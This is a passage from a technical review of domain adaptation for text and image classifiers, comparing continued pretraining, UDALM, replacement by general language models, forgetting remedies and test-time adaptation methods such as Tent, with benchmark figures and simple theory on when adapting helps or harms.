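| Yelp → SST-2 | 88.9 | 93.8 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 77.9 | 84.8 | 12.2 | 6.9 |

The Yelp classifier loses 9.3 points on SST-2, but a classifier trained on SST-2 would score only 4.9 points higher there. The other 4.4 points come from SST-2 being harder than Yelp, probably because one or two sentences contain fewer clues than a whole review. When an SST-2 classifier is tested on Yelp, it scores 3.8 points below the Yelp classifier, but its accuracy doesn't drop because Yelp is 4.4 points easier.

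Across the six sentiment pairs, the drop ranges from −0.6 to 9.3 points, while the headroom ranges only from 2.3 to 4.9. Both average 3.65, as they must when every dataset serves equally often as source and target, because the differences in difficulty cancel, as Calderon and colleagues point out. A team that looked only at drops would adapt the Yelp classifier for SST-2 and leave the SST-2 classifier alone on Yelp, though the possible gains differ by about one point. For SNLI and MNLI, ranking by drop gives the wrong order, because the drop is larger from SNLI to MNLI but the headroom is larger from MNLI to SNLI.

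The SST-2 classifier gets 5.6% of Yelp reviews wrong. Matching the Yelp classifier would raise its accuracy by only 3.8 points, but that would remove about two-thirds of its errors.

These figures are rough, mainly because the training sets differ in size. Yelp's is far larger than IMDB's, so part of the Yelp classifier's lead may come from having more examples rather than more relevant ones. RTE has the opposite problem, because its training set is tiny. The MNLI classifier scores 76.5% on RTE and the RTE classifier scores 75.1%, so the headroom is negative despite a drop of 8.3 points. The table leaves out the pairs with RTE because most of them compare two-label with three-label scores. The paper also reports in-domain accuracy on IMDB inconsistently, as 95.5% in one row and 93.3% in another. Only 95.5% fits the drops it reports, but if 93.3% were right, the Yelp classifier would have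 almost no headroom on IMDB.

### More pretraining on text from the target domain

Language models such as RoBERTa learn to predict hidden tokens in unlabelled text before being trained on a task. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested whether a second round of this pretraining, on text from the task's domain, improves a classifier.

"Don't Stop Pretraining" trained a separate copy of RoBERTa for one pass over each of four collections: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news articles and 24.75 million Amazon reviews. It then fine-tuned each copy on labelled examples from two tasks in its domain, eight tasks in all, and compared the results with those of a RoBERTa fine-tuned without the extra training. The scores are F1, averaged over five runs.

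| Task | Domain | Labelled examples | RoBERTa | With domain pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB sentiment | Reviews | 20,000 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 0.4 |
| Review helpfulness | Reviews | 115,251 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 1.4 |
| AGNews topics | News | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| Partisan news | News | 515 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 1.6 |
| RCT sentence roles | Biomedical | about 180,000 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 0.4 |
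| ChemProt relations | Biomedical | 4,169 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 2.3 |
| SciERC relations | Computer science | 3,219 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 3.5 |
| ACL-ARC citation intent | Computer science | 1,688 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 12.4 |

Training on 11 gigabytes of extra reviews raised the score on IMDB by 0.4 points. The largest gains were on scientific text. Gururangan and colleagues attribute this pattern to how much each domain differs from RoBERTa's original training text. They compared the 10,000 most frequent words in each domain and found that the original text shares much more vocabulary with news and reviews than with scientific papers.

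Distance explains only part of the gains, because the tasks that gained most also had few labels. RCT, which involves classifying the role of each sentence in a medical abstract, was tested with both many labels and few. Domain pretraining added 0.4 points with about 180,000 labelled sentences, the same as on IMDB, but raised the score from 79.3 to 82.5 with 500. A distant domain therefore seems to matter much less once the model has plenty of labelled examples. The 12.4-point gain on citation intent should also be treated with some caution, since the test set has only 139 examples.

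Pretraining on text from the wrong domain can lower a classifier's score. RoBERTa scored 94.1 on IMDB after pretraining on biomedical papers, a drop more than twice as large as the gain from pretraining on text from the right domain. On partisan news, pretraining on computer science papers lowered the score from 86.6 to 76.4, though that test set has just 65 articles.

Task-adaptive pretraining, a variant that takes much less compute, uses only the unlabelled text of the task's own training set. It raised the IMDB score to 95.5, slightly higher than pretraining on 24.75 million Amazon reviews did, and the two methods together reached 95.6. In the RCT experiment with 500 labels, it trained nearly 60 times faster than domain pretraining. But its benefits are narrow. A model pretrained on RCT text scored 80.4 on ChemProt, below the 81.9 of a RoBERTa with no extra pretraining, although both datasets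 are biomedical.

The best RCT result is encouraging for a team that can label a few hundred target examples. Gururangan and colleagues kept the 500 labels and used the remaining RCT sentences as unlabelled text, in addition to the biomedical papers. The score rose from 79.3 to 83.8, more than half of the way to the 87.2 that RoBERTa reached with all the labels.

Every model in the study learned the task from target labels, so the gains come on top of supervised adaptation, which is not quite the situation of the SST-2 classifier on Yelp. The IMDB result does show that once a classifier has 20,000 labelled reviews, more unlabelled reviews add very little.

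### Adapting with no target labels

Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021) ran a closer test in *UDALM*, adapting sentiment classifiers between Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, which gives twelve pairs of source and target. For each pair, they had 2,000 labelled source reviews and about 20,000 unlabelled target reviews. They used the target labels only for testing.

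They started from BERT, an earlier pretrained model of the same kind as RoBERTa, and first continued its pretraining on the target reviews. During fine-tuning, the model then learned two things at once, to classify source reviews and to fill in hidden words in target reviews. The loss was

L = λ · L_classification(source) + (1 − λ) · L_hidden words(target),

where λ is the share of labelled source reviews in each batch. With 4 source and 32 target reviews per batch, λ was 1/9. The second term keeps the model from forgetting the language of the target while it learns the task from the source.

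| Method | Average accuracy on target |
|---|---|
| BERT fine-tuned on source only | 89.93 |
| Pretraining on target text, then fine-tuning on source | 90.78 |
| Pretraining, then the combined loss (UDALM) | 91.74 |
| Pretraining, then adversarial training | 87.68 |

UDALM beat the source-only model on all twelve pairs, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. The average gain of 1.8 points removed about 18% of the errors. UDALM needed only about two hours on two consumer graphics cards and another hour on one. If adaptation caused the same fixed loss as in the food app example, equal to 600 errors, the average gain would offset it after roughly 33,000 reviews.

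Adversarial training, a popular approach to unsupervised adaptation, made the classifier worse on all twelve pairs, by an average of 2.3 points compared with no adaptation. This method trains the model to represent texts so that a second classifier cannot tell source from target. Karouzos and colleagues found it unstable even after careful tuning, while they barely tuned UDALM. A team without target labels would have had no direct way to notice the drop.

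Even the simpler method of pretraining on target text does not always help. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added unlabelled data to eight datasets with realistic shifts and tested the main families of methods that use such data. Continued pretraining did not help on the text datasets, one of which also consists of Amazon reviews. The only clear successes were on two image datasets, where the methods that worked relied on altering images in ways that have no well-developed equivalent for text.

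The type of shift may explain the disagreement over Amazon reviews. Karouzos and colleagues adapted classifiers from one product category to another, such as from books to kitchen appliances. Sagawa and colleagues adapted them to new reviewers and measured accuracy on the reviewers for whom the classifier did worst. New reviewers probably use much the same vocabulary as the old ones, so training on extra text from them adds little.

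### Are the usual test shifts too easy?

Adaptation may have gained so little on film and product reviews because researchers chose easy shifts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues make this criticism in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023) and single out SST and IMDB, a common pair in robustness research. Both datasets contain film reviews, and their average embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.85, among the highest of the pairs measured.

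They also trained a T5 language model to classify Amazon reviews as positive, negative or neutral, and tested it on six other sentiment datasets. It scored 90.9% on Amazon, 92.7% on IMDB and 89.3% on Yelp, but only 49.9% on tweets from SemEval and 47.4% on DynaSent, a dataset of sentences that people wrote or selected to mislead sentiment classifiers. Random guessing would score about 33%.

Similarity to Amazon was a poor predictor of these accuracies. DynaSent scored 0.57, higher than Yelp at 0.49 and IMDB at 0.37, yet the classifier was about half as accurate on it. An operator who used similarity to decide which texts to trust would have wrongly favoured DynaSent over the other two.

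For their benchmark, BOSS, Yuan and colleagues chose datasets that differed from the source and caused large losses. This makes BOSS a good test of methods for hard shifts, but it cannot show how common hard shifts are, which is why Calderon and colleagues object to such benchmarks. Their own study of shifts between natural topics and genres found generally milder losses, which is compatible with the BOSS results. Film and product reviews are an easy case for a sentiment classifier, so a team that expects tweets or hostile users should not rely on results from reviews.

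BOSS also tests an alternative to adaptation, replacing the classifier with a general language model. The table compares T5 models fine-tuned on the source (Amazon for sentiment, MNLI for inference) with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The prompt for gpt-3.5-turbo contained instructions, either alone or with a few labelled examples.

| Test set | Fine-tuned T5 | Language model, no examples | With source examples | With target examples |
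|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (source) | 90.9 | 85.6 | 87.8 | – |
| SST | 75.2 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| SemEval | 49.9 | 68.3 | 65.3 | 66.8 |
| DynaSent | 47.4 | 74.5 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| MNLI (source) | 89.4 | 68.8 | 68.1 | – |
| WANLI | 63.3 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| ContractNLI | 37.1 | 50.8 | 49.6 | – |
| ANLI | 36.2 | 46.8 | 49.5 | 49.7 |

The fine-tuned classifiers did better than the language model on their own domains, by 21 points on MNLI, but worse on most of the shifted data. On DynaSent, the language model led by at least 27 points, so much of the T5 classifier's collapse there was avoidable. On SST, where the shift was milder, replacing the classifier would have gained less than 2 points, and Yuan and colleagues note that large language models are more expensive to run.

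Target examples in the prompt were not clearly better than source examples from Amazon. Replacing the source examples with target ones added about 2 points on DynaSent and made almost no difference on SST. With text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, the same change lowered scores by more than 3 points on both SST and SemEval. Putting a handful of target examples in a prompt is therefore a much less reliable way to adapt than fine-tuning on 500 labels.

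Yuan and colleagues warn that the language models may have seen some of the test data during pretraining, which would inflate their scores. But the models they compared are three years old and current ones are far more capable, so replacement is probably more attractive now than these figures suggest.

### Adapting a language model without losing what it knew

Adapting a language model to one domain can damage its other abilities, which matters when a company uses the same model for many purposes. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting, and most recent work on adapting language models tries to reduce this forgetting.

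The size of the loss varies widely. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examined versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models further pretrained on large amounts of code or mathematics. Forgetting of general knowledge was low to moderate. The mathematics models showed significantly more of it than the coding models, and larger models showed less than smaller ones. In *CPR for LLMs*, Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026) found a greater loss from fine-tuning on labelled domain examples, which reduced general capability by 3.4% to 14.5%.

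Ki and colleagues avoid most of this loss by keeping both models. The original model writes the answer, and a router switches to the adapted one for tokens where the original would fail and the adapted one would succeed. The adapted model supplied about a third of the tokens. General capability fell by at most 0.5%, and performance in the domain was 1.4% to 5.5% better than with the adapted model alone.

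Other methods change the training instead. *ADEPT* (2025) adds capacity at the layers that matter least for general ability and adjusts how much different groups of parameters change. In *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrite the new examples so that the model learns them through procedures it can already carry out. They keep the steps of a solution and remove the domain's vocabulary. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a sequence of mathematics domains, this reduced the worst loss from 42.4 points to 7.1.

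A simpler remedy is replay, which mixes some general text into the new training data. Kotha and Liang (2026), as summarised in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), found that replay can also improve performance on the target task, and that it helps more when the original pretraining contained little target data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* compares adapting a finished model with including the domain's text from early in pretraining. Early inclusion was better at every level of replay, and its advantage was largest in domains that ordinary pretraining data covers poorly. This is consistent with the small gain on IMDB, since film reviews are common on the web.

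Adapting a sentiment classifier to a new domain can make it worse on its original one, even though it has no general abilities to lose. Suppose a share w of its inputs comes from the new domain, and adaptation gains g points of accuracy on those inputs but loses f points on the rest. Overall accuracy then changes by wg − (1 − w)f points. If a fifth of the inputs come from the new domain and adaptation gains 1.8 points on them, as UDALM did on average, a loss of 0.45 points on the rest cancels the benefit.

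Keeping both classifiers avoids this trade-off, provided the system can select the right one for each text. Perplexity separated SST-2 from Yelp almost perfectly, so it could work well for choosing between the classifiers, even though it was no use for deciding which reviews to reject. Mistakes would also matter much less here, because a Yelp review sent to the SST-2 classifier would still have a 94.4% chance of getting the right label.

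## Corrupted images: when adapting at test time helps and when it harms

Test-time adaptation (TTA) changes an image classifier while it is in use, whereas UDALM and continued pretraining change a text classifier beforehand. TTA needs neither labels nor the source data, so its fixed cost k seems close to zero. But an update can make the classifier worse, and without labels nobody would notice.

Most experiments on TTA use corruption benchmarks. CIFAR-10-C takes the test images of CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten classes, and applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C do the same for datasets with 100 and 1,000 classes. The corruptions change how an image looks but not its class, so they are background shifts. Their effect on accuracy ranges from slight to severe, which makes the benchmarks useful for finding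 out where adaptation starts to help.

### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a standard range. Each channel of the network responds to some visual feature, such as an edge or a texture. The layer turns a channel's response z into

γ (z − m) / s + β,

where m and s are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and an offset that the network learned in training. Normally the layer goes on using the m and s of the training data. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recomputed them from the corrupted images instead. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposed the same correction at about the same time.

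Suppose a channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on clean photographs, and fog changes these to 8 and 1. A response of 7 is now below average, but normalising it with the old statistics gives (7 − 5) / 2 = 1, which indicated an above-average response on clean photographs. The new statistics give (7 − 8) / 1 = −1, so the later layers again receive the kind of input they were trained on, without any change to the network's learned weights.

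A small batch gives unreliable estimates, so Schneider and colleagues mix the two sets of statistics:

m = (N × m_source + n × m_batch) / (N + n),

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of images in the batch, and N sets how much the source statistics count. With N = 16 and n = 32, the batch has two-thirds of the weight, and the mean in the fog example would be 7.

On ImageNet-C, this raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight images. Accuracy reached 50.7% when the statistics came from all 50,000 images with the same corruption. All 25 networks in a widely used software library improved.

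The correction only works if the images in a batch are shifted in the same way. When Schneider and colleagues mixed the corruptions within each batch, the error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. They also found no gain on clean ImageNet or on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set that closely imitates the original. For networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, the benefit on ImageNet-C disappeared, and the largest network got slightly worse. They suggest that training on that scale can remove the difference in means and spreads between clean and corrupted images, which would leave little to correct.

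Recomputing the statistics also relies on the images having a typical mix of classes. If one user of the food app uploads forty photographs of pizza, every image strongly activates the channels that detect melted cheese. Their new mean is therefore high, and subtracting it removes much of the evidence that the pictures show pizza.

### Tent: training on the model's own confidence

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go one step further and also change γ and β. They do this by reducing the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty:

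H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability that the model assigns to class c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With two classes and natural logarithms, it is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1.

Tent works as follows:

1. A batch arrives, and each normalisation layer computes m and s from it.
2. The network labels the images, and the system returns those labels.
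3. The system averages the entropy of the predictions and calculates how a small change in each γ and β would affect it.
4. It moves every γ and β a little in the direction that lowers the entropy. The change affects the next batch.

These parameters make up less than 1% of the network. The rest stay fixed, because in this setting the network's parameters are the only remaining record of the source data. When Wang and colleagues let the method update all of them, it never beat the unchanged model.

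The idea is plausible because confident predictions are more often correct and corruption makes predictions less confident. But across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C, Wang and colleagues found only a weak rank correlation (0.22) between the change in entropy and the change in loss, the measure of error used in training.

Lowering entropy favours whichever class is already ahead. If a model assigns 0.6 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog", an update will tend to push it towards "cat", even if the picture shows a dog. For a single image, the model can trivially minimise entropy by giving all the probability to the leading class. Tent reduces this problem by using the same γ and β for a whole batch, but a network that labelled every image "cat" with full confidence would still have zero entropy. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that errors can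 accumulate during these updates, and reports that adapting on high-entropy images can reduce accuracy. If the stream contains images from new classes, Tent can also make the model more confident in its labels for them, all of which are wrong.

The table gives error rates from Wang and colleagues. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Test | Unchanged | Recomputed statistics | Tent |
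|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, highest severity | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C, highest severity | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 71.3 | – | 79.8 |

Tent removed about two-thirds of the errors on severely corrupted CIFAR-10-C images, and most of that gain came from recomputing the normalisation statistics on the test images alone. When a classifier trained on MNIST was tested on SVHN, Tent lowered its already poor accuracy, probably because most of the predictions it reinforced were wrong.

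Wang and colleagues found that Tent also failed to help on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which researchers made by repeating the procedures used to collect the original datasets. Models make more errors on both than on the originals, but no single corruption accounts for the difference. These sets are closer to the case of a classifier that generalises well than heavily noisy images are.

### Where adapting made a good classifier worse

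An average over a whole benchmark can hide losses on its easier parts. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (preprint, August 2026) therefore looked at each of the 75 conditions in CIFAR-10-C separately. They used one network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. For each condition, they reset the network to its original state and gave it 10,000 images in batches of 200.

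| Severity | Unchanged | Recomputed statistics | Tent | Gain from Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90 | 90.37 | 90.87 | 3.97 |
| 2 | 81.34 | 88.33 | 89.12 | 7.78 |
| 3 | 74.92 | 86.50 | 87.55 | 12.63 |
| 4 | 67.64 | 83.38 | 84.79 | 17.15 |
| 5 | 56.49 | 79.56 | 81.42 | 24.93 |

Over all 75 conditions, Tent raised accuracy by 13.29 points (95% interval 10.28 to 16.29), and recomputed statistics raised it by 12.17 points (9.40 to 15.10). The intervals reflect variation between conditions but not between networks, because only one network was used.

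Tent was less accurate than the unchanged network in 6 of the 75 conditions, and recomputing the statistics lowered accuracy in 7. Both methods did worse on brightness changes at severities 1 to 3 and on the mildest fog, contrast and defocus blur. Recomputing the statistics also did worse on fog at severity 2. Guha Majumdar and Saha report that the unchanged network already classified at least 90% of images correctly in these conditions.

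The losses were small. On the mildest brightness change, Tent lowered accuracy by 1.14 points and recomputing the statistics lowered it by 0.79. For a network that was wrong on no more than 10% of images, a loss of 1.14 points still means at least 11% more errors. On the heaviest impulse noise, Tent raised accuracy from 27.08% to 66.96%.

An operator who could not tell these two conditions apart should usually adapt. If every batch came from one condition or the other, Tent's gains would offset its losses once 2.8% of batches had the heavy noise, because 0.028 × 39.88 is about equal to 0.972 × 1.14. But an app that never receives heavily noisy images would lose about a point and gain nothing. The average gain of 13.29 points would be a poor guide to its results, because that average weights all 75 conditions equally.

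An accuracy of 90% doesn't always separate the cases where adapting helps from those where it harms. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) reports results for a smaller network, ResNet-18, at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C. On brightness, recomputing the statistics lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 90.6%, which fits a 90% boundary. But it also lowered accuracy on JPEG compression, from 73.1% to 71.4%, so low accuracy doesn't guarantee that a particular correction will help. JPEG compression may damage details in ways that a change of mean and spread can't undo.

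Guha Majumdar and Saha also tested EATA, a version of Tent that skips uncertain or redundant images and penalises changes to important parameters. It raised accuracy by 12.25 points on average, and its accuracy in each condition differed from that of recomputed statistics by only 0.09 points on average. The filter settings probably explain this small difference. Their version skipped an image if its predicted probabilities had a cosine similarity above 0.05 with a running average of earlier predictions. If that average is spread evenly over ten classes, even a fully confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.32 with it, so the filter would exclude almost every image. The result is therefore weak evidence of how EATA would perform with a looser filter.

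Recomputing the statistics worked better with each increase in batch size, but Tent did not improve as consistently. On six of the corruptions, Tent scored 83.82% with batches of 32, 85.06% with 128 and 84.77% with 512. Larger batches mean fewer updates for the same number of images, which may explain the slight fall between 128 and 512. None of the methods collapsed in a run of 256 batches with no reset between corruptions. The study varied the corruption but not the mix of classes.

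### How large must a shift be?

A simple model from Jhawar and Wang's September 2026 preprint, *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?*, helps explain why adapting to a mild shift can do harm. Each input is one number. The two classes are equally common and normally distributed, with means −μ and μ, each with standard deviation σ. The source classifier separates them at zero. In deployment, every input shifts by the same amount δ.

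Keeping leaves the threshold at zero. Its error rate is

½ [Φ((δ − μ)/σ) + Φ(−(δ + μ)/σ)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For μ = 2 and σ = 1, this is 2.3% with no shift and 8.0% when δ = 1.

Recentring, a simplified stand-in for TTA, averages n unlabelled inputs and moves the threshold to that average. This removes a shift of any size, but the average of a finite sample has some random error. A single input has variance μ² + σ², where μ² comes from the difference between the classes and σ² from the variation within each class. The average of n inputs has variance (μ² + σ²)/n.

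For a small displacement of the threshold from its best position, the extra error is roughly proportional to the square of the displacement. Keeping therefore adds an error of about aδ², and recentring adds about a(μ² + σ²)/n, with the same constant a. The two are equal when

δ = √(μ² + σ²) / √n.

Jhawar and Wang prove that for every n there is exactly one positive critical shift, and that this formula becomes more accurate as n grows. Recentring works better than keeping above that shift and worse below it.

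With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the numerator is √5, or about 2.24. The critical shift is about 0.40 for n = 32 and 0.22 for n = 100. Without recentring, the error rates at these shifts are about 3.1% and 2.5%, compared with 2.3% when there is no shift. Recentring on 100 inputs would therefore help once the shift lowered accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

That threshold is low, so under the theorem, an operator with large batches has little reason to keep the model. But real networks estimate thousands of statistics rather than one, and the theorem assumes that every input moves by the same amount and that the classes remain equally common.

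### When the mix of classes changes

The mean can also move when the proportions of the classes change but each class's distribution stays the same. If three-quarters of the inputs now come from the positive class, the mean rises from 0 to 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. Recentring then moves the threshold to 1, where it misclassifies many positive inputs.

The best threshold actually moves left. Positive inputs are now more common, so a doubtful case is more likely to be positive. Jhawar and Wang give its position as

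(σ²/2μ) log((1 − π)/π),

where π is the share of positive inputs. For π = 0.75, it is −0.27.

The table compares this case with a real shift that produces the same mean. It assumes a very large batch, so the average is exact.

| What changed | New mean | Error when keeping | Error when recentring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input moved right by 1 | 1 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Positive share rose to 75% | 1 | 2.3% | 11.9% |

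With more data, recentring corrects a true shift more reliably, but it also goes wrong more reliably when only the class shares have changed. An operator who sees only the mean can't tell which has happened. A histogram would help here, because a change in class shares makes one peak taller, while a true shift moves both peaks and leaves their heights equal.

### Identical inputs, opposite actions

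In some cases, even a complete description of the unlabelled inputs is not enough to tell whether adapting will help. Jhawar and Wang construct an example with two "worlds" and three possible inputs, each of which occurs as often in one world as in the other. The original and adapted classifiers assign different labels to the first two inputs, and the worlds differ only in which labels are correct.

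| Input | Share | Label if kept | Label if adapted | Chance of positive, world A | Chance of positive, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | positive | negative | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 25% | negative | positive | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 30% | negative | negative | 18.75% | 6.25% |

The resulting error rates are:

| World | Keep | Adapt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 56.25% | 25.00% |
| B | 21.00% | 52.75% |

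Any rule that chooses an action from the unlabelled inputs must behave the same way in both worlds, so it can't be right in both. If the worlds are equally likely, every such rule chooses wrongly at least half the time and adds at least 15.6 percentage points of error on average. Neither more unlabelled data nor a better algorithm would change this.

The two worlds relate inputs to labels differently, so an operator who knew that the shift was purely covariate could rule out at least one of them. But that knowledge would have to come from outside the unlabelled inputs, for example from knowing that somebody replaced the camera. Jhawar and Wang acknowledge that the underlying argument is standard in statistics and present its application to TTA as new.

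### The same pictures in a different order

The problem also arises in less artificial settings, because TTA depends on which images arrive together. Jhawar and Wang compared keeping the model unchanged with four adaptation methods on CIFAR-100-C: recomputing statistics, Tent, and the later methods DeYO and ROID. Their 675 settings combined 15 corruptions, three severities, five arrangements of the image stream and three random seeds. The arrangements varied the class proportions and the order of the images.

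Keeping the classifier unchanged was best in 339 settings, or 50.2%. ROID was best in 277, Tent in 34 and DeYO in 25, while recomputing statistics alone was never best. The 50.2% depends heavily on which settings the researchers chose to include, so it is not an estimate of how often keeping the classifier unchanged is best in practice.

Keeping the classifier unchanged was the best action half the time, but that is a weak argument for never adapting, because it lost a lot of accuracy the rest of the time. Always keeping it gave accuracy an average of 4.98 points lower than choosing the best action in each setting.

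In each of 270 pairs of settings, the researchers used the same images and changed only their order, from random to correlated. The best action changed in 157 pairs. A summary of the images that ignores order is identical for both settings in a pair, so it can't show that the best action has changed. On DomainNet-126, a dataset of photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, reordering changed the best action in 33 of 36 pairs. Keeping was the best action in all 36 correlated settings, while ROID was best in most of the random ones.

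Jhawar and Wang then trained programs to choose an action before any adaptation. The table shows how much accuracy each program lost on CIFAR-100-C compared with the best action.

| Basis for the choice | Points lost | Best action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 4.98 | 50.2% |
| Simple summary of uncertainty, ignoring order | 1.71 | 63.7% |
| MORPHEUS, an earlier selection method | 1.17 | 67.6% |
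| Summary that includes changes over the stream | 0.31 | 76.6% |

On DomainNet-126, eleven numbers were enough to choose correctly in 93.3% of settings. They measure how the unchanged model's confidence, outputs and predicted classes vary from one group of images to the next. A team can log them without labels, and a long run of similar predictions is a warning against recomputing statistics. But the advantage of tracking order disappeared on randomly generated streams, where MORPHEUS lost 0.21 points and the order-based method lost 0.34.

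The best action also depends on batch size. In a subset of the CIFAR-100-C settings, it differed between batches of 20 and batches of 200 half of the time. A method that performs best in a test with batches of 200 may therefore be the wrong choice for an app that processes 20 photographs at a time.

### Larger models and tighter deadlines

After working together on recomputed statistics, Rusak and Schneider made a much stronger case for adaptation, with colleagues, in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021). They tested entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling, in which a model trains on its own predicted labels. They report consistent gains across network designs, sizes and types of pretraining, including large-scale pretraining. On ImageNet-sized datasets, pseudo-labelling worked better than entropy minimisation when they used a loss function that tolerates some wrong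 labels.

This is compatible with the harm that Jhawar and Wang found, because the two groups of results mainly reflect different assumptions about deployment. Rusak and colleagues studied a fixed, systematic shift and let the model adapt over several passes through the target data. A camera on a production line under constant lighting fits those conditions, but a phone app that receives dim, bright and blurred photographs from different users does not.

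Heavily pretrained models can still gain from adapting at test time. Recomputing means and spreads may have little effect on them, while updating parameters still helps. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that update prompts, small added modules, the inputs themselves or the whole network. Most vision transformers have no batch-normalisation layers, so results on recomputing these statistics don't apply to them directly.

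CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and a program adds their corruptions evenly and without regard to content, so the benchmark is a poor guide to the exact accuracy at which a hospital or a food app should stop adapting. It is still good evidence that adapting can do harm, and that the harm depends on severity, batch size and order. The reversals on DomainNet-126 show that the effect of order is not limited to artificial corruptions.

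Adaptation also takes time, which these accuracy figures don't include. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) evaluates TTA methods under deadlines. In one scenario, images arrive at a fixed rate and the system loses any batch that arrives while it is too busy to take it. If the system serves a share α of the batches, adapting the model beats leaving it unchanged only when the adapted model's accuracy on those batches exceeds a/α, where a is the unchanged model's accuracy.

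This requirement is hardest to meet for a model that already does well. A classifier that is right on 18% of heavily corrupted images could lose half of its batches and still be more accurate overall if adaptation raised its accuracy above 36% on the rest. A classifier that is right on 92% would become less accurate overall if it lost more than 8% of its batches, even if adaptation made it perfect on the rest. In 211 of 240 time-constrained tests on ImageNet-C, the method that won most often without a time limit did not win. Sreeram and colleagues conclude that no method is best under every constraint.

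### Spending a few labels on the choice

A few labels might be enough to identify the best action when unlabelled data isn't, which is not always the case. PORTAL, the system Zhang and colleagues propose, uses labels to choose for each batch between the unchanged model and several adapted versions.

For each batch, every version first makes its predictions. PORTAL then sets some images aside as candidates for labelling and uses the others only for deployment. One label tests all the versions at once, because they have all made a prediction for the same image. Images on which every version agrees can't affect the comparison, so PORTAL requests labels for images where the versions disagree and where the label could change which version it chooses.

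It stops asking when no affordable set of labels could put another version ahead, or when the possible gain is smaller than the price of a label. If the leader is ahead of a rival by an estimated d, and the standard deviation of that estimate is s, the expected gain from resolving this comparison completely is at most

½ (√(d² + s²) − d).

With a lead of 5 points and a standard deviation of 5, this limit is about 1 point of accuracy. With a lead of 10 points and a standard deviation of 2, it is about 0.1 points, and further labels are unlikely to be worth collecting. PORTAL sums this limit over all the rivals.

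The most striking result comes from PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the photographs. One adapted version recomputed the statistics and averaged the predictions for each image and its mirror image. It worked well when images arrived by style or in a random mixture. When they arrived grouped by class, it had these results:

| Method, images grouped by class | Accuracy |
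|---|---|
| Always adapt | 22.58% |
| Keep | 50.88% |
| Choose with PORTAL | 51.28% |

Always adapting lost 28.3 points. PORTAL avoided that loss but beat keeping the network unchanged by only 0.4 points, so almost all of its benefit here came from not adapting. The unchanged network was also wrong on about half of the images, so this result shows adaptation failing on a hard shift, not on a classifier that generalises well.

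On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, always adapting scored 79.65%, compared with 57.48% for keeping and 79.26% for PORTAL, which used about 612 labels on the whole set of corruptions. A team that is sure it faces severe corruption in well-mixed batches can simply adapt. PORTAL is more useful for a team that doesn't know what will arrive, since it was at most 0.4 points behind the better fixed policy in both tests.

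A few labels often can't show which of two similarly accurate versions is better. Zhang and colleagues compared two adapted versions on brightness changes and JPEG compression, labelling images at random. Even 75 labels left a 24% to 39% chance of choosing the worse one. If two versions disagree on a tenth of the images, for example, 75 random labels include only about seven or eight that distinguish them. Choosing the worse version matters less when the two are nearly equal in accuracy, which is also why PORTAL often stops before identifying the better one with confidence.

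Old labels can also lead to the wrong choice. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues abruptly changed which labels were correct without changing the predictions. A version of PORTAL that weighted all past labels equally stopped requesting new ones and kept its old choice, and accuracy fell from 72.21% to 22.54%. Giving older labels less weight raised accuracy to 67.66%. A team that stops adapting because the unchanged model did better in an early check would need to repeat the check.

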